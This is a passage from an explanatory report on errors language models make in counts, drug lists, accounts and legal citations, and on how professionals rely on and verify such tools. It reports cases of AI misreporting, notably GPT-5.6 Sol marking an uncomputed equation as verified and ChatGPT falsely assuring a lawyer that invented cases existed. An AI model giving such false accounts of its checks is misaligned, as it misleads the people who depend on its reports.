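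"False claim" is the safer general term because using it requires only comparing the reply with the record. "Deception" is reasonable when the record also contains the truth, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol marked an uncomputed equation as verified. If a model makes a false claim because it lacks information about its tools, it may stop once the developer supplies that information. But if it has the information and leaves it out of the reply, it needs different training or a check that doesn't rely on its own account.

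## Errors in medical, legal, financial and research work

Much professional work depends on counts, lists and totals that the reader assumes are complete and correct. A doctor who reads a list of six current drugs assumes the patient takes no others, and a lender assumes the totals on a balance sheet are right. Researchers have started testing language models on this kind of material. The scores show how often the finished work is wrong, but because the tasks combine text operations with professional judgment, a low score doesn't always mean that the model miscounted.

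### Medicine: counts, drug lists and dates

Counting entries in a patient's record is the medical task closest to the list tests. Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025), in *EHRStruct*, gave 20 models tables of simulated patients' data and asked 100 questions for each of 11 tasks. They repeated the test on real intensive-care records and found a similar pattern. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and medical and technical reviewers checked them. Each model had to answer in a single reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for simulated patients:

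| Model | Count | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 92 | 82 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32 | 41 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 21 | 30 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 37 | 12 |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely counted correctly, but it scored 72% and 90% on two tasks that involved adding or subtracting related values, so its trouble was not with arithmetic in general. Four of these five models did better on averages than on counts or sums. An exact average normally requires both a count and a sum, so the three sets of questions were probably not equally hard. None of the nine specialist medical models counted correctly more than 20% of the time. Using a system that let the model write and run a program greatly improved counting accuracy, to 97% for Gemini 2.5 and 96% for Gemini 1.5.

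A drug list has to be complete as well as accurate. When patients move between hospitals or go home, staff compare their existing drugs with the new prescriptions, a job called medication reconciliation. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested five open models on the first step, listing the current drugs, with the data in four formats. The records covered 200 simulated patients with 1 to 16 active drugs each. Every prescription was marked as active or not, so the models only had to pick out the active ones and copy their names.

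Llama 3.3 70B produced a perfect drug list for 196 of the 200 patients when it read the raw records. Every drug it listed was correct, so all its errors were omissions. A doctor who only checked each listed drug against the record would have missed them. When the model received the prescriptions as a timeline, it produced only 174 perfect lists.

Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, produced 87 perfect lists from the raw records. It produced 153 when the text put the active drugs first under their own heading, so that the model had little to do except copy them. The smaller models' lists became much less complete once a patient had more than about 7 to 10 active drugs, and patients who take many drugs are the most at risk from a mistake.

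Pator reports that omission was the main error in all 20 combinations of model and format. But in the published averages, omission leads in only 15 of them and ties in the other five. Four of the ties come from a model that gave no usable answers.

Real records are harder because they can contain contradictions. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude answer the questions that hospitals complete for a national heart registry. The test covered 25 patients and 232 questions, though not every question applied to every patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Two trained abstractors, whose job is to fill in such registries, had already answered the questions separately and settled their disagreements.

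The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of the answers before discussing them. Claude matched their final answer exactly 87% of the time and partly another 2%. The comparison favours the abstractors because their own answers became the standard, but this can't explain a gap of that size.

Accuracy varied widely between questions. Of the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, Claude got 61 right for every patient, including date of birth, diabetes and hypertension. It gave the correct arrival date and time for only 20% of patients. A triage note, an ambulance handover and a bill may each give a different time, and someone has to work out which one the registry requires. The prompt told Claude to decline when it was unsure, but it declined to answer only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about the timing of events. Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, employs two of the four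 researchers, and the other two are its advisers.

Models can also miss relevant entries in a patient's record. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), systems that made a single search of the record found 43% of the relevant entries with one search method and 58% with another. They answered 25% and 22% of the questions correctly, respectively.

Missing information is also hard to detect in a summary. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a language model graded 52 summaries of mental health patients' histories and gave all of them the top mark for faithfulness. By a separate measure, the summaries included only about 52% of the medical concepts in the source. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so not all of the omissions are errors. But the grading model judged only the statements in each summary, so it would have given the same mark if the summary had left out a serious allergy.

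### Finance: correct entries and wrong totals

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could turn business documents into accounts. The models received sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers from invented businesses. For 480 sets, the model had to write a journal entry for each transaction, naming the accounts and the amount, and then produce a balance sheet, which states what the business owns and owes. Another 230 sets contained a contradiction that the model was supposed to report instead of producing accounts.

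The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. To find out where the errors came from, the researchers ran each model's own entries through a bookkeeping program. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet it wrote itself was right in only 6.7%. The gap was 26 to 31 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. So these models often recorded the right amounts but failed to combine them correctly, a step that ordinary accounting software does reliably. When given tools such as a calculator, the models rarely used them.

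In a smaller set of tests, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction about citations lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. An auditor who followed one of these citations would find the wrong invoice.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks, each of which every model attempted eight times. The models had spreadsheets, accounting software and code execution. Accountants wrote a list of requirements for each task, averaging 13.7 requirements. Claude Fable 5 met the most, at 56.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it met every requirement in all eight attempts on only 2.6% of the tasks. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any attempt.

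These tasks are harder than a typical month's bookkeeping, because the researchers chose ones on which three leading models scored low. The results still show that access to code doesn't solve the whole problem. The researchers used a language model to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. It attributed none of the failures to tool use and most to reasoning errors, such as basing a calculation on the wrong figure. In seven cases, the model being tested worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it.

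One published attempt by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 shows how a model can reach a wrong conclusion from a check it actually performed. The model had to compare a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in its general ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, so the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense instead of recording them in the ledger account for client costs. The fees were missing from both balances, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document with instructions for treating them.

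### Law: finding clauses and checking whether they still apply

Contract review often begins with finding every clause on a given subject and extracting its exact words. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on this task for 41 types of legal risk. The models did much worse on less common types and on longer clauses. A junior lawyer might also overlook these clauses, so the models did worse where their help would be most useful.

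A correctly copied clause can still be out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models that review answers detect when an answer relies on a clause that a newer one has replaced. In one condition, the reviewing model received both versions of the clause. In another, it also received a status line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted up to half of the links. If a clause's link was deleted, the status line no longer marked the clause as replaced, but the model could still compare the two texts.

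The incomplete record reduced the share of outdated clauses caught by four of the six models with results for this comparison, from 92% to 67%, 41% to 7%, 33% to 17% and 13% to 0%. Another model stayed almost the same, at 32% and 31%, and the sixth caught none in either condition. Each figure comes from only six or nine clauses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction suggests that models gave the official-looking record more weight than the text in front of them. A simple lookup program flagged exactly the clauses that the record marked as replaced, so it missed every clause whose link was gone.

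People who use specialist products still need to check citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

### Research: data extraction and interview coding

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and combines their results. To count how many trials used a placebo or reported a side effect, reviewers first have to extract those details from each paper, and any extraction error carries over into the count.

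*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested three models from 2024 on extracting 14 background items from each of 36 studies. Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of these items without error, Gemini 1.5 Pro 90.2% and ChatGPT-4o 81.6%. ChatGPT-4o's figure fell to 64.4% for the studies' outcomes, the numbers a review's conclusions depend on.

The gap between simple and complex items can be much larger. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested two methods on 10 sources. The methods extracted 83.3% and 100% of simple citation details correctly, but only 9.6% and 15.8% of the more complex and subjective items. The sample was small, and the open-ended answers probably made the complex items harder to score as well as to extract.

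An average can also hide the fact that almost every study needs correction. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 72.93% accurate on average and missed 7.92% of the data, and no study's data was extracted entirely correctly. Cost figures were wrong about a quarter of the time.

Newer models seem to make milder errors. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies and found that most faulty entries were partly correct, typically missing a minor detail such as a range. At least one of the two models was right in over 90% of the fields for some types of data and in about 84% for others. These figures are an upper limit on the pair's combined accuracy, since a reviewer who sees two different answers still has to work out which is right.

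Qualitative researchers face a different task. They read interviews and attach labels, called codes, to passages on particular subjects. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, had GPT-5.2 apply three codes from a published study to 23 interview transcripts. For each code, the model decided whether the subject came up and counted the mentions. It went through every transcript twice, and the table gives both totals where they differ:

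| Code | Transcripts, GPT-5.2 | Transcripts, original study | Mentions, GPT-5.2 | Mentions, original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics review boards | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent language and procedures | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

Lu and colleagues describe the transcript totals as closely aligned. However, GPT-5.2 read fewer than the 30 interviews in the original study, so it found the subjects in a larger share of them, and the totals don't show whether it chose the same transcripts. The difference in mentions is clearer, since the model found a third to two-thirds more. It may have overcounted, or it may have noticed passages that the original researcher missed or treated as a single mention. The tool stores the quoted passage for each mention, so someone could settle this by reading the passages.

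For every transcript, the two passes agreed on whether a subject was present, and their counts never differed by more than one. This consistency doesn't show that the model's higher counts were correct.

### Where models match or beat people

People also leave things out. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* compared the research tool Elicit with people on seven types of information from 20 clinical trials. Elicit extracted more than the human reviewers in 29.3% of comparisons and the same in 20.7%. In 45.7% the two only partly matched, and in 4.3% Elicit's version deviated. "More" refers to the quantity of information, so the extra details may not all have been useful.

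Models have also done well at writing codes for interviews. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know who had written each set preferred the model's codes to those of experienced researchers in 58 of 95 choices, or 61%. They found the model's codes concise and specific, but said the human codes had thematic depth. There were only four evaluators, so the margin could easily reflect their personal tastes. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found a similar split, with models rated higher than people on easy sentences and lower on complex ones.

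*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B was right 96.4% of the time when looking up facts in the shortest quarter of medical records and 93.8% of the time in the longest quarter. The accuracy of another model, Llama-Poro 2 70B, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records contained more text than it could process. A hospital that tested this model only on short records would not have discovered the problem.

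Models do best when the answer is clearly defined and appears in one place, as in much routine work. Claude, for example, answered all 61 registry questions correctly. Counts and lists that depend on finding every relevant item don't meet these conditions.

### How small error rates add up over 200 records

Suppose a model classifies 200 invoices, patient records or studies and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 are right is

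0.99^200 ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. The average batch would contain two errors. To have a 95% chance of a perfect batch, the model would need an accuracy of 0.95^(1/200), which is about 99.97%, or one error in roughly 3,900 records.

*Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy dropped noticeably as calculations required more steps, because a mistake in one step tended to affect the next.

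A correct total does not prove that the model classified every record correctly, because a record wrongly counted as "yes" can cancel out one that the model missed. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, the model will get the total right about 31% of the time but the whole batch right only 13% of the time. The total may then be good enough for a summary table even though the list of patients or invoices behind it is wrong.

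As with copied text, real errors tend to cluster, and this changes the result considerably. Imagine that nine batches out of ten cause no errors, and that in the tenth the model misreads a rule and gets 10% of the records wrong. The average accuracy is still 99%, but 90% of batches are now perfect, while the bad ones contain about 20 errors each. More generally, if a model's accuracy q varies between batches and errors are independent within each batch, then

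average of q^200 ≥ (average of q)^200

so the chance of a perfect batch is at least 13% for any such mixture with an average of 99%. Clustering makes perfect batches more common and bad batches worse.

In the heart registry, Claude's overall accuracy was about 90%, but accuracy varied widely between columns. Claude was right about diabetes for every patient but wrong about the arrival time for about four in five. The data would have been perfect for a researcher who needed only the diabetes column, but almost useless for studying delays in treatment.

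Simple checks can also miss clustered errors. Someone who inspects 10 random records from a batch with a 10% error rate has about a 35% chance of seeing no errors. Running the model again may not help either, since it can misread the same rule in the same way. GPT-5.2's two passes through the interviews agreed closely with each other, but both differed from the original study.

A wrong total is harder to notice than a failed program, because a failed program usually stops with an error message, while a total of 187 looks as reasonable as the correct 189. Using code doesn't completely remove this danger. *FHIR-AgentBench* describes agents that found the right patient data and then wrote faulty programs, some with syntax errors, which stop a program, and some with logic errors, which can produce a believable number. A reviewer can at least read the program and find the wrong rule, but if the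 model answers directly, the reviewer has only the number.

### Mata v. Avianca

In his 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel described how a New York lawyer came to cite court decisions that did not exist. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases, but his firm's legal database gave him limited access to them, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". When he asked it for cases that supported his argument, it made them up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases, and the firm filed it on March 1.

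Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it replied that they were real too. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

It is unclear whether these false assurances influenced anything Schwartz filed, because he gave two accounts of when he asked for them. His affidavit of May 25 said ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before submitting the brief or the copies of the cases that the court later demanded. On June 6 he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was invented, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. If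 the June account is true, the assurances came too late to influence either filing. Castel called the explanations "shifting and contradictory" and treated them as evidence of bad faith.

Schwartz had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's word. He had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, and Avianca's lawyers had told the court in March that they couldn't find most of the cases. He and LoDuca still did not withdraw them.

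Avianca's lawyers and the court spent time looking for the invented cases. Judge Castel sanctioned the two lawyers responsible and their firm, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of decisions about invented material in court at about 712 in December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the number had grown to 2,184, according to the company Vaquill. Both figures come from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which lists the tool, the type of false material and the penalty, but not whether the tool claimed to have checked its answer. The total therefore can't show how many people, like Schwartz, asked for confirmation and received a false assurance.

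### Near misses and inferred risk

In a clearer recent example of a false claim of checking, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly described an equation as verified in an OpenAI research draft. The order of events is undisputed. The case counts as a near miss because the draft was internal and OpenAI reports no damage from it.

The medical and financial tests provide evidence of risk, not harm, because nobody in them received the wrong drug or lost money through a wrong balance sheet. Pator's patients and the businesses in both accounting tests are invented. Matheson and colleagues used real records, but trained abstractors had already established the correct answers.

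To estimate harm from a model's omissions, a hospital would need to know how often staff use the model's lists, how many missing drugs they notice and how many of the omissions they overlook affect a patient. It would also need to know how accurate staff's lists are without the model. Pator cites research that found medication discrepancies in over 60% of patients who moved between places of care. Because discrepancies are so common, a model that occasionally misses a drug could still improve the average list. But it could also leave out drugs that a nurse would have included, and a test on simulated patients with no human comparison can't show which would happen more often.

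## How professionals rely on these tools and decide whether to adopt them

A drug missing from a model's list does no harm if a nurse notices and adds it. Whether nurses check for missing drugs depends partly on how much they trust the list, and people can trust a tool too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) and to miss problems the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A doctor who overlooks a drug because the model left it out makes an error of omission.

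*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite pattern, algorithm aversion. People stop using a tool after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and they judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that the trust of people using an automated aid to find faults changed more when the aid failed than when it gave a correct recommendation.

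### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

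The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

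The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the level without advice. The paper also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, so they may defer more on long lists.

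Experience gives some protection. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

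| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often such errors would occur in a hospital.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 questions alone. The doctors could then change their answers after seeing ones with citations from CORA, a system that searches medical literature. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

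When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported CORA, and those who were already unsure may have found a citation more convincing, so these figures don't prove that the citations changed their minds.

Professionals can also trust a model's wrong number over documents. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documentary evidence.

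Professionals may rely on these tools less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

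### Whether training and warnings help

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The course did not make them immune to errors in that output, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear how much the course helped.

The standard warning under a chatbot's reply seems to do very little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After each student chose a diagnosis, the researchers showed them an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a change. Students in both groups also gave the advice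 little weight, so there was little misplaced trust for a warning to correct.

More specific warnings have had mixed results. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some students said they had trusted AI with mathematics from the start or had run short of time. People who already trust computers to count might likewise disregard a warning about counting.

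In another experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, participants received cash for correct answers and learned after each item whether they were right. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither ended it. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

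### Good advice that goes unused

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have ignored good suggestions or prompted the model less skilfully than the researchers did.

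Later trials found clearer benefits. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining AI with the judgment of 70 clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, although the combination still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1-preview, the legal research tool Vincent AI and no AI. The sample was 127 law students, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), and each did two tasks in each condition. Michigan Law (2025) reports that the students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose significantly on five, by 50% to 130%. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial shows how useful the tools were to students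 but provides much less evidence about whether a lawyer would catch a mistake.

### Whether an easy failure lowers trust in harder work

Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "seventeen" may well wonder what else it gets wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this kind of inference in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest.

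In one study, 911 participants estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve a problem, saw its result on a different problem, and then estimated again. As they would when judging a person, they lowered their estimate more after a failure on a problem that people find easy, and raised it more after a success on a hard one.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents unhelpful answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some saw answers close to the topic, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others saw equally unhelpful answers that were further from the topic, such as advice on baby food in response to the same question. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second.

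Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but mostly did not find it. They showed 577 American adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when they were on the most complex, a difference that was not statistically significant.

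Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. They also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. So failing at an easy task probably affects people's opinion of a tool more than their use of it, and affects newcomers more than regular users.

None of these participants was a professional judging a tool for their own field, and Anthis and colleagues tested only one kind of task. Counting and diagnosis differ much more than the tasks in that study. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. But Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people generalized from mathematics to physics but not to literature. If that holds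 at work, a miscount would damage trust in a tool's balance sheets more than trust in its letters.

### Whether it should

One view is that a failure on an easy task is valuable evidence because it contradicts the common assumption that someone who writes fluently about tax law can also add up a column. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's errors are local and hard to predict, so it can answer one prompt correctly and fail on another that looks much the same. Good average performance is then of limited use to someone who can't tell which prompts the model will get wrong. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that appeared similar. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the consultants' work suffered when they misjudged whether a task was within the model's competence.

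The other position is that counting letters has almost nothing to do with diagnosis or drafting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading models have passed human experts on many well-specified tasks while remaining uneven elsewhere. A firm that rejects such a model because it miscounts the letters in "strawberry" gives up benefits over a task it never needed. A product that runs code can also avoid the error by using code to count.

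How much a miscount should matter can be put as a calculation. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a model drafts well. After seeing a miscount, it should update its odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(miscount, if it drafts well) / P(miscount, if it drafts badly)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that a human clerk drafts well, which is odds of 4 to 1. Clerks who draft well miscount a short list 1% of the time, and those who draft badly 10%. One miscount cuts the odds to 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance. If language models that draft well miscount 50% of the time and those that draft badly 60%, the same miscount only lowers the chance from 80% to 77%.

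Dai and Fan found only a weak correlation between how far a model can count and how well it answers science questions, which suggests that real models are closer to the second case. I think the sceptics of letter counting are therefore right about drafting as a skill. Their argument is weaker when applied to the draft itself, which may contain a total, a list of exhibits or a statement that nothing is missing. A miscount is direct evidence about how far to trust those parts. Code access only partly solves the problem, because a model that can run code often doesn't, as Laban and colleagues found with document editing.

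The opposite inference is probably more dangerous at work. A lawyer who has just read an excellent memo from a model has little reason to suspect errors in the table at the end. Dreyfuss and Raux saw this mistake in a further experiment, where 117 participants repeatedly assigned problems to people or to an AI. People did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Yet 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to the AI when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

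### Who uses these tools, and why others hold back

The use of AI in law has grown quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. It also cites surveys of legal aid staff in Illinois, in which 90% reported little or no use of AI in 2024 and 74% reported using it a year later.

In a 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, reported by Legal Cheek, 42% of legal professionals had little or no trust in AI, and 47% said that AI automation had caused conflict in their team. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Paragon places lawyers and has an interest in the results. Dimitrov (2026) also reports that lawyers' concern about errors and hallucinations has risen sharply, even as use of the technology grows.

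Paragon's respondents were most willing to give AI process work, such as classifying documents and flagging risks, and more reluctant to give it decisions that require judgment. Among them, 45% considered final contract approval off-limits to AI, 42% ethics and compliance decisions, and 37% litigation decisions. This division makes sense as a safeguard against bad judgment, but less sense as a safeguard against skipped items and wrong totals, which arise in process work.

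According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), doctors' scepticism about AI models often comes from not being able to see how a model gathered the evidence for its conclusion. Citations address this concern, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues they were also associated with doctors abandoning correct answers.

These survey figures all concern use, trust or errors in general. They don't distinguish an invented case from a miscounted schedule or a false report of finished work, so they can't show whether anyone has rejected a tool over miscounting or false reports. Trust is also not a measure of results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people's trust in delegating to AI was linked to how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not to how complete or valid the work was.

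### Duties to verify

Professional rules increasingly make the user responsible for checking the output. According to guidance summarized in *From Process to Evidence*, American lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and should check its output to a degree that suits the task and the tool.

California may go further. The State Bar has proposed a comment to its rule on competence that would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* notes that the state's highest court had also asked the bar to consider guidance on AI agents.

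Other proposals specifically concern citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a second Californian amendment, which would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Both respond to the problem courts see most often, but neither is aimed at errors such as a list of contracts with three missing. California's other proposed amendment would cover such a list because it applies to "any output".

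Checking that a case exists is also not enough. Of the 2,203 court matters in the tracker that Demir cites, 933 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

Courts elsewhere enforce similar duties. In the British case *Cork v Smith*, the judge criticized a "cavalier attitude" to accuracy, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2026). The case led to a referral to the solicitors' regulator, and the firm agreed to pay the extra costs.

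### What checking costs

A duty to verify everything can use up the time the tool saved. If a 50% rise in productivity means doing the same work in less time, a 60-minute task takes 40 minutes, and more than 20 minutes of extra checking makes using the tool slower than working without it. With a 130% rise, the top of the range Schwarcz and colleagues report, the task takes 26 minutes, which leaves 34 for checking.

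Whether checking the output is enough depends on the work. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, a law teacher recalls at first overlooking several plausible inaccuracies in students' AI-assisted assignments and finding them only after several hours on each assignment. The article uses the term "verification drift" for the temptation to stop checking. The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) all stressed human verification. Some would let AI make a first pass through recorded evidence but would still watch the recordings themselves. The tool might then help them notice more, but it would save little time.

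Automated checking reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent with search tools found 84.4% of the errors but needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer who checked every warning would investigate about three sound citations for every two bad ones, and would still miss the errors GPT-5 hadn't flagged.

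## Tests of remedies: written-out steps, code, retraining and checking

Checking everything by hand can take longer than doing the work without a model, so it helps to prevent as many errors as possible beforehand. Users can ask for written-out steps or code, but retraining a model or changing how it processes input text is mostly up to developers.

### Written-out steps

To answer "how many r's are in 'strawberry'?" directly, a model has to recover the letters inside each token, pick out the r's and add them up before it writes anything. Spelling the word with a running tally splits this into ten small steps:

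s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

At each step, the model only has to write the next letter, compare it with "r", and either repeat the previous number or add one. The letter and the previous total are both in the text, so the model doesn't have to track either internally. The main remaining difficulty is spelling the word correctly.

Xu and Ma tested several reasoning methods on their letter questions. Sampling several worked answers and taking the most common one was the most consistent method, but sampling more answers brought no clear further improvement.

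The same idea can control the length of a text. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that 11 models, answering directly, counted one or two words almost perfectly but were right less than 20% of the time on average when there were ten words. The question asked for the number of "tokens", so some models may have counted something other than words. The paper's prompt for producing a text of an exact length makes the model count down to zero in steps of one, so that the number of words left is always written down.

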